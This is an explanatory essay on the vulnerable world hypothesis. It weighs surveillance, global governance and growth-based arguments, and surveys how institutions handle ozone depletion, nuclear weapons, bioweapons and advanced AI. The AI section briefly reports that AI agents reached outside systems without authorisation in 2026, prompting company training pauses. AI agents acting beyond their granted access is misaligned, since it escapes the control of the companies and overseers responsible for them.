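|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92% | 99.2% | 99.92% |
| 80 | 45% | 92% | 99.2% |
| 800 | 0.03% | 45% | 92% |
| 8,000 | practically 0% | 0.03% | 45% |

Keeping the means from nine-tenths of these people helps about as much as making the police ten times less likely to miss an attempt. If all 8,000 had the means, the police would have to miss no more than about one attempt in 800,000 to have a 99 per cent chance of stopping every attempt.

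Police would not always have to stop every attack to keep the death toll below the threshold of 15 per cent of humanity. If each bomb killed a million people, 1,200 bombs would have to go off to reach it, so stopping nine attackers in ten would be enough. But 800 cities would still be lost, and world output might well fall by more than half. With a pathogen that killed 1.2 billion people or more, a single successful attack would reach the threshold. The calculation also assumes that attempts succeed or fail independently, but an attacker who found a way past the police could publish it for others to use.

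### Restricting technology and changing motives

Because the hypothesis is conditional, Bostrom considers four ways to make one of its conditions false: restricting technological development, changing people's motives, building extremely effective preventive policing, and establishing effective global governance. He thinks only the last two offer general protection.

Bostrom considers it unrealistic to halt all technological development, since that would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Governments can still discourage particular lines of research. His example is laser isotope separation, which could make it easier to enrich uranium for a bomb. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly justify that risk.

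He calls a broader version of this idea differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that defences are ready before the weapons they must stop, or at least soon afterwards. For example, a researcher might improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks and hesitate to make DNA synthesis machines cheaper. This can be worthwhile even if somebody will eventually invent everything possible, because a month's delay could matter if the danger is high until a defence is ready. The approach does not solve the problem if the defence is much harder to develop than the weapon, or if attackers keep the advantage even at technological maturity.

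Changing motives would help most where few actors matter. The ability to launch a safe first strike would be much less alarming between two countries that trusted each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing motives would help far less if weapons of mass destruction were easy to make. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would use such weapons, would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether the weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone alive. That range spans nearly four powers of ten, and halving the number of attackers is a change of only 0.3 of a power of ten, or about 8 per cent of the range.

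People in general would have to become much more altruistic to prevent a disaster like worse global warming. Bostrom suspects that half the world's population would take a harmful action to save less than 1 per cent of their income. If people became twice as altruistic and required a saving of 2 per cent, civilisation would be safer only when the private gain was between 1 and 2 per cent.

He also considers narrower measures. Censorship cannot stop people abroad from rediscovering an idea. Controls on materials fail if the materials are as common as glass. Threats of punishment do not deter people who are willing to die. One laboratory's caution achieves little if a less careful one soon runs the same experiment.

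### Policing everyone, everywhere

That leaves preventive policing and global governance. Policing would have to stop people who cannot be deterred, while global governance would have to stop states from striking first or refusing to cut emissions. Some dangers would require both. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, any country that refused to monitor its citizens would put every other country at risk.

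Bostrom accepts that one dominant superpower could serve as the governing authority instead of a world government, for the narrow purpose of preventing devastation. He adds that the argument supports only the power to suppress acts that almost everyone opposes and to resolve the most serious conflicts between states.

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might involve. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the video and sound as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone or the police. The software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces until an investigation needs them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how a government might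 use the system.

Bostrom calculates that the whole world could run this scheme for less than 1 per cent of its output if the cost fell to around $140 per person a year. That would be about $1.1 trillion a year for 8 billion people. The $140 is an assumption, not an estimate of the current cost. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's figures put the cost of having an AI system watch each person, using about as much computing power as a human brain, at roughly $2,400 a year even after two decades of falling prices. Bostrom's tags would therefore need much simpler software for most of the monitoring.

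False alarms could be a more serious problem than cost. If the system wrongly identified one innocent person in 10,000 as a plotter, it would flag about 800,000 innocent people along with the 8,000 real plotters, a ratio of 100 to 1. Bostrom thinks the public would probably accept jailing people at that ratio after losing several great cities. They seem unlikely to accept it beforehand.

Yet Bostrom argues that a government could not safely wait for the first attack. Building such a system would take years, while a blogger could post instructions for a new weapon within days of the underlying discovery. States might build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. Bostrom acknowledges that this could make oppression more likely, and he concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance. He does not say whether that reason outweighs the reasons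 against them.

### Whether such technologies exist

Robin Hanson replied to a draft in a 2018 blog post, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He noted that many people in the technology industry believe small groups are becoming able to do more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, but he had never seen a data series showing this trend. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly's 2012 claim that a person working alone could kill no more people than a lone person could 2,000 years earlier. Anders Sandberg had found that the lethality of weapons rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, a nuclear weapon was about as lethal as an AK-47 rifle, and the heaviest weapons needed large support teams.

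These observations are evidence against the idea that the danger from individuals has grown steadily, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis itself, which requires only one sufficiently bad discovery. Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of the power of explosives up to 1944. A commenter on Hanson's post also pointed out that a thief could get a weapon without paying to build it.

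Michael Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023) gives a reason to distrust intuitions about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, predicted "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. The main barrier is the fissile material, and nobody knew beforehand that it would be so hard to make.

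Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one, and the idea of a fire spreading across the planet would have seemed absurd to them. But magnesium burns hot enough to take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could start such a fire.

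He has not done the detailed calculations for this example. Even if the chemistry works, the example shows only that a civilisation could be vulnerable without suspecting it, and is no evidence that ours is. But it helps answer the argument that any easily caused disaster would already have happened by chance. Random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of molecules, while a scientist who understands the chemistry can search directly for the dangerous ones.

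Nielsen calls the rough opposite of Bostrom's view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such a technology is extremely unlikely ever to appear. He implicitly assumed this for most of his life but now doubts it. Neither view can be tested in the usual way, because both concern every technology people might ever invent. Someone could refute the friendly view by inventing a cheap device that destroyed civilisation, but even that would not prove that the disaster had been nearly inevitable.

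### Whether defences and partial measures are enough

A technology's danger depends on what else exists. Nielsen's example is fire, which is much easier to live with in a city with fire-retardant materials, a fire brigade and building laws. Similarly, whether a virus causes a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity. A discovery that would be a black ball today might be grey in a world with better vaccines and air filters.

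Those defences may not arrive in time. Nielsen argues that markets supply too little protection because much of the benefit goes to people who don't pay for it, and he suggests taxing technologies for the harm they cause to others. Bostrom hypothesises that at some point defences will not keep pace. His cases show what could happen if attackers had the advantage, but he offers no general law of attack and defence to establish his hypothesis.

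Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures in fields where black balls seem most likely. In biology, these include tracking important materials, checking the backgrounds of laboratory staff, protecting whistleblowers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that customers do not need their own machines. He warns that such measures cover only some dangers and may work only for a time.

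The table of attackers suggests that controls on equipment could still remove most of the risk. If they kept the means from all but 80 of the 8,000 attackers, police who stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts would have about a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all. Fissile material has been a bottleneck of this kind for nuclear weapons, and no non-state group is believed to have ever possessed a nuclear weapon. The case for watching everyone is therefore strongest for a weapon that people could make at home from common materials, and it is uncertain whether any such weapon is possible.

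Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law", because a very unlikely disaster that would justify more governance is hard to weigh against an equally unlikely one that would justify less. Bostrom considers the disadvantages of his remedies well known, so he says almost nothing about them. Hanson replies that anyone who looks for unfamiliar benefits of stronger governance should look just as hard for unfamiliar costs.

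### Growing out of danger

The danger may be temporary because richer societies buy more safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster technological progress usually makes long-run survival more likely, even if it raises the risk for a while. They study existential catastrophe, a higher threshold than Bostrom's devastation.

Their first model uses a hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, that depends only on the level of technology. The cumulative risk, *X*, is the sum of the hazard over all future time, and the probability of survival is e^(−*X*). Suppose civilisation must pass through a dangerous stage with a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year before it becomes safe. If the stage lasts 100 years, *X* is 0.2 and the chance of survival is about 82 per cent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 50 years and the chance rises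 to about 90 per cent. If progress stops during the dangerous stage, catastrophe is eventually certain.

If the hazard never falls towards zero, *X* is infinite at any speed, so speed cannot help. It cannot make things worse in this model either, but the model gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe.

The second model supplies a reason by letting society trade consumption for safety. The level of technology, *A*, sets the most that people could consume. They actually consume *Ax*, where *x* is between 0 and 1 and is lower when safety policy is stricter. The hazard is proportional to *A*^α*x*^β, where β is greater than both α and 1. If policy doesn't change, better technology always raises the hazard.

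Suppose α is 1, β is 2, and technology improves a hundredfold. If *x* stays at 1, the hazard rises a hundredfold. If society cuts *x* to one-twentieth, people consume five times as much as before, while the hazard falls to a quarter of its original level (100 divided by 20²). A society can therefore become both richer and safer if it gives up much of what it could have consumed.

Poor societies would not choose this, because they need the extra consumption. As people grow richer, another dollar matters less to them and protecting their lives matters more. The hazard may therefore rise at first and later fall, a pattern that Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar curve some economists have proposed for pollution.

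The key condition is that the benefit of extra consumption diminishes quickly enough. For this hazard function, the equations imply that losing 1 per cent of consumption must hurt the rich less than the poor. If it hurts both equally, the hazard still falls, but so slowly that catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

Suppose instead that the hazard peaks at 0.2 per cent a year and then halves every 35 years. The cumulative hazard from the peak onwards is about 0.1, which gives roughly a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. With a peak of 2 per cent, the chance is only about 36 per cent, so a society could be more likely than not to perish even though its hazard is falling.

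Some evidence suggests that wealth changes priorities in this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a "pivot to safety" and cites health's rising share of spending and the sharp growth of research on alternative energy. Health spending is an imperfect comparison because the person who buys a medical treatment receives most of the benefit, while protection from a pandemic also benefits people who paid nothing.

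The result also depends on technologies advancing together. In one of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's examples, safety improves on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up. Cumulative risk then goes from finite to infinite, so acceleration reduces the chance of survival to zero. This supports Bostrom's case for differential technological development and means that the argument for faster growth in general does not justify speeding up every technology.

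Another exception is danger from the act of discovery itself. If each new experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and never doing them would reduce it. Bostrom's strangelet disaster is an example. Easily made weapons, by contrast, pose a risk every year until someone finds a defence. In a December 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may easily be high.

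### Doubts about a temporary "time of perils"

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the idea that a young technological civilisation passes through a "time of perils" and becomes safe if it survives. The philosopher David Thorstad examines this idea in *High risk, low reward*. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent per century, humanity would survive only about four more centuries on average. Anyone who believes both that current risk is high and that a very long future is likely must therefore expect the risk to fall sharply and soon.

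Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 per cent. If the perilous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01 per cent per century, the reduction is worth as much as 160 centuries of human life at today's level. If the period lasts 20 centuries, the reduction is worth three centuries. If it lasts 50, the reduction is worth a tenth of a century, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

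Thorstad finds little support for such a steep fall in risk. Sagan and Ord hoped that humanity would grow wiser, but Thorstad says neither explains how wisdom would reduce the risk so much. Greater unity might help, since a united world would care about everybody's safety. But China and India each already contain more than 15 per cent of the world's population, so uniting either with the rest of the world would multiply the number of people it had reason to protect by less than seven. Thorstad thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

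He considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts the version in Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. That model treated consumption as the source of danger, while most people who worry about engineered pathogens or AI blame technology. The 2024 model answers this objection by making the hazard depend directly on technology. It does not fully answer another objection, that safety research can create new dangers. For example, a system that could push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. The 2020 draft warned that catastrophe might be unavoidable if growth increased the danger strongly and the returns to research diminished rapidly.

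Thorstad's most serious objection is that real governments do not act like the planner in the model. Safety benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to leave the expense to others, and politicians facing an election soon have little reason to pay for benefits that arrive much later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the curve from turning down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse their result. Their model assumes that somebody can already make and enforce safety policy, an ability that Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition lacks.

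Carl Shulman raised a related objection in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 EA Forum discussion. He argued that fear of conquest can drive governments to spend on war and dangerous technology however rich their people become. The Cold War is an example. According to Bostrom, the United States spent about $9.3 trillion (in 2018 prices) on nuclear arms, and the superpowers' arsenals reached 70,000 warheads in 1986, after four decades of economic growth. Each side had more to lose as it grew richer, but neither could remove the danger by spending more on its own safety, because much of that danger came from the other side's weapons.

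## How existing institutions manage catastrophic risks

Governments have tried for decades to control dangers that cross borders. They have almost eliminated the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and they have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without ending the danger of nuclear war. They have also banned biological weapons, but no international body checks whether states obey the ban. Most of the rules on advanced AI are less than three years old.

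In all four areas, the responsible institutions need to be able to detect a danger, reach a decision, enforce it against a powerful state or company, and revise rules that turn out to be wrong. Bostrom's two governance gaps, in preventive policing and global cooperation, mainly concern reaching and enforcing decisions. An institution can also fail because nobody notices the danger or because nobody can change an outdated rule.

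| | Detect | Decide | Enforce against the powerful | Revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone depletion** | Well, though monitoring is shrinking | Well | Well, except for exempt uses | Well |
| **Nuclear weapons** | Well for declared material, less well for secret sites | Seldom | Hardly at all against nuclear-armed states | Seldom |
| **Biological weapons** | Poorly | Seldom | Poorly | Seldom |
| **Advanced AI** | Largely through companies' own reports | Quickly for voluntary measures, slowly for binding ones | Strong powers in the EU, but very new | Easily for some EU rules |

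### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into use around 1930 as safe replacements for the toxic or flammable gases in refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that screens out ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had settled what caused the loss.

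Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The atmosphere responds slowly because the chemicals last for decades. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, the WMO, reports that their level over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since about 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. If current policies continue, the agency expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

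The size of the Antarctic ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to recovery. WMO (2026) reported that the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone at its worst in 2025, over a quarter less than the 1990–2010 average of 50.1 million. The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, which ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold Antarctic air. It reached 10.5 million square miles, and the NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine levels of 2000. Even in a bad year, the Montreal Protocol had therefore prevented a hole perhaps a tenth to a fifth larger.

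Ozone depletion was easier to solve partly because a small number of chemical companies produced most CFCs. One of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could therefore count what left the factories rather than monitor everyone who owned a refrigerator.

Substitutes for CFCs were also within reach. DuPont had resisted regulation for years, but in 1986 it endorsed international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. A company with a good research department could expect to sell the replacements, and a worldwide rule would stop its competitors from undercutting them with CFCs.

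The Montreal Protocol restricts trade in ozone-depleting chemicals between members and non-members. A country that refused to join would lose suppliers and customers, and would lose more as other countries joined. Similar increasing returns helped the QWERTY keyboard, but here they spread a safeguard. Poorer countries also had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a Multilateral Fund paid much of their cost. Every country has now ratified the original treaty.

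The Montreal Protocol's targets were easy to tighten. The 1987 version required rich countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 the members agreed to eliminate them by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. A two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries can tighten the limits on any chemical already covered. The change then binds every member without a new round of ratification.

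Adding a new group of chemicals is harder, because an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires countries to cut HFC use by 80 per cent by 2047, which could prevent up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. By November 2026, 176 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*.

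Scientists can detect illegal production of a banned gas by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 American researchers reported that emissions of CFC-11, which every country had agreed to stop producing, had been rising for several years. Researchers used other measurements to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The production was detected without forced inspections of Chinese factories or reliance on the government's own figures.

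Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the world is losing its means of tracking the ozone layer's long-term recovery. Monitoring still matters because, according to KT Press, the HFC-23 emissions that countries report differ from the amount that atmospheric measurements imply.

The treaty also exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, the raw materials for other products. Assessments used to assume that about 0.5 per cent escaped. Reimann (2026) puts the typical figure at 3.6 per cent of production, and production is rising. Leaks at the higher rate could delay ozone recovery over the mid-latitudes by 7 years, with a range of 6 to 11. MIT's *regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years* reports that, in the researchers' scenarios, ozone returns to its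 1980 level in 2065 with no leaks, 2066 with leaks of 0.5 per cent and 2073 with leaks of 3.6 per cent. The treaty's members could still tighten the exemption.

Funding is another weakness. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, allAfrica reports. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million, including $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier years. The total is about 57 per cent of the panel's lowest estimate and 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026. Part of the money pays for licensing systems and trained technicians, without which a country may be unable to enforce the limits it has accepted.

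### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to put atomic energy under international control. A new authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of the work, starting with uranium mines, and send inspectors into every country. No state could use a Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its own bombs once the controls were working.

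The Soviet Union wanted to reverse the order of Baruch's plan by banning and destroying all bombs before setting up controls. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its research while only the Americans had bombs, whereas the Soviet proposal would have required the Americans to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing.

The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin had already ordered a full bomb programme in 1945, so changing the order of the plan's steps might not have saved it.

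Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, five countries that already had nuclear weapons could keep them for the time being but promised to negotiate disarmament. The others promised not to acquire any, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Almost every state has joined, though India, Pakistan and Israel have not.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Each state declares how much it has, and the inspectors compare its accounts with their own measurements. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and it aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

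Accounting alone cannot show whether plutonium is missing from a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are accurate to 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore also use cameras and seals, which show whether anyone has moved or opened a container.

Undeclared material is a worse problem. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, parts of it at sites they had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA introduced an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and information, but each state decides whether to accept it.

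When inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's board can report the state to the Security Council, where the five recognised nuclear powers each have a veto. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations. Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, responded the next day by attacking Iranian nuclear sites.

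The treaty's overall record is better than these cases suggest. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are now nine. They had an estimated 12,241 warheads in January 2025, about 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). American security guarantees, the cost of a weapons programme and fear of attack also discouraged governments from building bombs, so nobody knows how many would have done so without the treaty.

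#### The 2026 review

The members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. They can adopt a final document only if nobody objects, and they last did so in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without one.

Accounts differ over why the 11th NPT Review Conference ended without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran and argues that these conferences should not concentrate on regional disputes. Jiji Press describes a disagreement about disarmament. Geo News reports changes to the draft that reflect both problems. Negotiators failed to agree even after removing a reference to Iran's "non-compliance", every mention of North Korea's weapons programme, and a direct call for the United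 States and Russia to begin talks on a new treaty.

A unanimity rule makes failure likely even among countries that mostly agree. If each of 190 members independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.995¹⁹⁰, or about 39 per cent. The same text would almost certainly pass under the two-thirds majority that the Montreal Protocol requires for tighter limits. Real governments do not decide independently, but under unanimity a single determined objector can still block a text.

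The NPT remains in force, although its members have repeatedly failed to agree on a final document at their review conferences. Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (November 2026) found that they were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy. These failures do not release any member from the treaty, but they leave the members without an agreed way to respond to a new danger.

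#### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that checks on compliance had lapsed long before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and President Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023. Russia also stopped exchanging the data the treaty required, though both governments said they were keeping to the limits.

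Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not accept and wants a new treaty that includes China. Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He pointed to China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, which New START did not cover. Russia replied that Britain and France should then take part too, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

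A three-way treaty with a common limit on warheads would be difficult to agree because the stockpiles are so unequal. The United States and Russia have about 4,000 warheads each, while China has just over 600 and may have 1,000 by 2030. A limit at China's present level would require the other two to scrap about 85 per cent of their stockpiles, and one at their level would allow China to expand its own more than sixfold. China has so far refused to join.

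In February the American and Russian governments agreed that they should start arms control talks soon. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the talks had not begun by late September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday". In October Trump said he was willing to discuss disarmament with Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in China the following month, according to the Vietnamese newspaper An Ninh Thủ Đô (*Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm*, 2026). On 16 November the American ambassador to NATO said a treaty among all the nuclear powers was possible, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti (*В США допустили появление нового договора об ограничении вооружений*, 2026). None of these statements limits the number of warheads.

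### Biological weapons and dangerous DNA

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped found the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

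Inspecting for biological weapons is harder than inspecting for nuclear ones. Unlike plutonium, bacteria reproduce, so a laboratory can grow a large quantity from a tiny sample, and weighing its stock proves little. The equipment used to grow bacteria for weapons can also be used to make vaccines. In 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch violators while exposing the secrets of honest laboratories and companies.

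Supporters of inspections can answer that imperfect checks may still deter. A secret programme with a 10 per cent chance of discovery each year would have about a 65 per cent chance of being found within a decade. But inspections deter only if the risk of discovery is real and a finding has consequences. Inspectors who regularly cleared guilty laboratories could do harm by giving other governments false confidence.

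According to Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), the Biological Weapons Convention had four staff and an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. The organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has about 500 staff. More money would not give the convention's officials a right to enter laboratories, but they would need more staff to make much use of such a right if they had it.

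Governments reopened the question of verification in December 2022. EIN Presswire's *The Ninth Biological Weapons Convention Review Conference* carries a US statement welcoming a new working group, whose subjects include compliance, transparency and advances in science. The group, which also needs consensus, came close in December 2024 to recommending two new bodies, one to follow scientific developments and one to organise help for poorer countries, but could not agree.

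Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. In 2001, the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol for the convention. Software might find suspicious patterns in purchases, publications or satellite images, but it cannot be used to inspect a laboratory whose government withholds the data. The convention's next review conference is due by 2027.

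The convention binds states, so it relies on national laws to stop someone like the biologist in the first section's hypothetical country. One practical control is to screen orders for synthetic DNA. When a customer sends a company a genetic sequence, the company can compare it with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is before making and shipping the DNA.

Many of the largest suppliers of synthetic DNA have screened orders voluntarily since 2009. In 2024 the American government told researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen. An executive order of May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace that policy. Britain's guidance, also from 2024, is voluntary.

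Voluntary screening protects less than its market share suggests. If companies with 80 per cent of the market screened every order, they would stop fewer than 80 per cent of dangerous customers, because anyone who knew the system would order from the other companies. Honest customers have little reason to prefer a supplier that asks more questions and takes longer, so a company that screens pays for the screening and can lose business to less careful competitors.

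Talks on natural pandemics have also been slow. World Health Organization members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025 but postponed the rules on sharing pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Nine rounds of negotiation since July 2025 have not settled those rules, according to the Austrian News.at report *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*. Poorer countries could send samples and receive no vaccine, while richer countries could promise vaccines that they later need at home. Negotiators now have until May 2027 to agree on the rules.

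### Advanced AI

Binding rules on the most capable AI models come mainly from the European Union and a few US states. International and US federal measures are mostly voluntary.

| Measure | Status | Consequence of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Binding, with EU enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
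| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Civil penalties |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | No legal penalty |
| US–China dialogue, announced September 2026 | Voluntary | No legal penalty |
| Company pauses in 2026 | Voluntary | The company decides when to resume |

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group by default if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and require a company to withdraw it from the European market.

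California's law relies more on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and if somebody's life is in imminent danger, they must notify an authority within 24 hours. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a European fine could reach $600 million, while a single Californian penalty would be at most $1 million. Publicity and lawsuits might worry the company more than the Californian penalty. State AI laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court.

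Dangers that arise before a model's release are harder for the EU to control, because the AI Act exempts models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. California addresses these dangers more directly by requiring large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the developers make those assessments themselves, so officials may learn little about dangers they overlook.

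In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems without authorisation. Both companies paused some of their training during the summer. In September, after another incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. A company can make such a decision in days, while governments took two years to agree on a treaty after the ozone hole was discovered. But a company that pauses falls behind any competitor that carries on, and its own managers judge when the danger has passed.

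The White House accord, signed by Trump and six technology companies on 29 September, covers internal controls and outside auditors. These auditors could help with detection if they had full access and could publish their findings. The accord gives no court or regulator the power to punish a company that breaks its promises.

The United States and China have announced a channel for discussing AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue. The channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit what either country builds, and neither has agreed to inspections.

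### Why prevention falls short

Thorstad's objection in the previous section, that countries leave the cost of safety to one another, applies to any public good, a benefit that nobody can withhold from those who do not pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion and would prevent $100 billion of harm, spread equally over twenty countries. Each country would save only $5 billion, so none would buy the safeguard alone, even though it is worth buying for the world as a whole.

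On ozone, the United States had reason to act even if no other country did. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the country benefits worth about $3.6 trillion, mainly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If only the United States had cut its emissions, it would still have gained about $1.4 trillion, or some 65 times the cost. Such estimates depend heavily on how one values lives saved decades later, but the benefits exceeded the cost by so much that even a far lower estimate would have supported the same decision.

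Ozone protection was therefore a public good that the largest producer could have afforded to provide by itself. The Montreal Protocol still had to bring in other countries, which it did through its fund and trade rules. But its success is weak evidence that governments can cooperate when each would prefer to hold out. By contrast, the most powerful states believe that unilateral nuclear disarmament would leave them worse off.

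Short political horizons are a second obstacle. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, a government with a four-year term has about a 96 per cent chance of leaving office before it happens. Over fifty years, the chance of the disaster is about 39 per cent. A minister who funds prevention will probably have no visible result to show voters, who cannot easily tell a disaster she prevented from one that was never going to happen.

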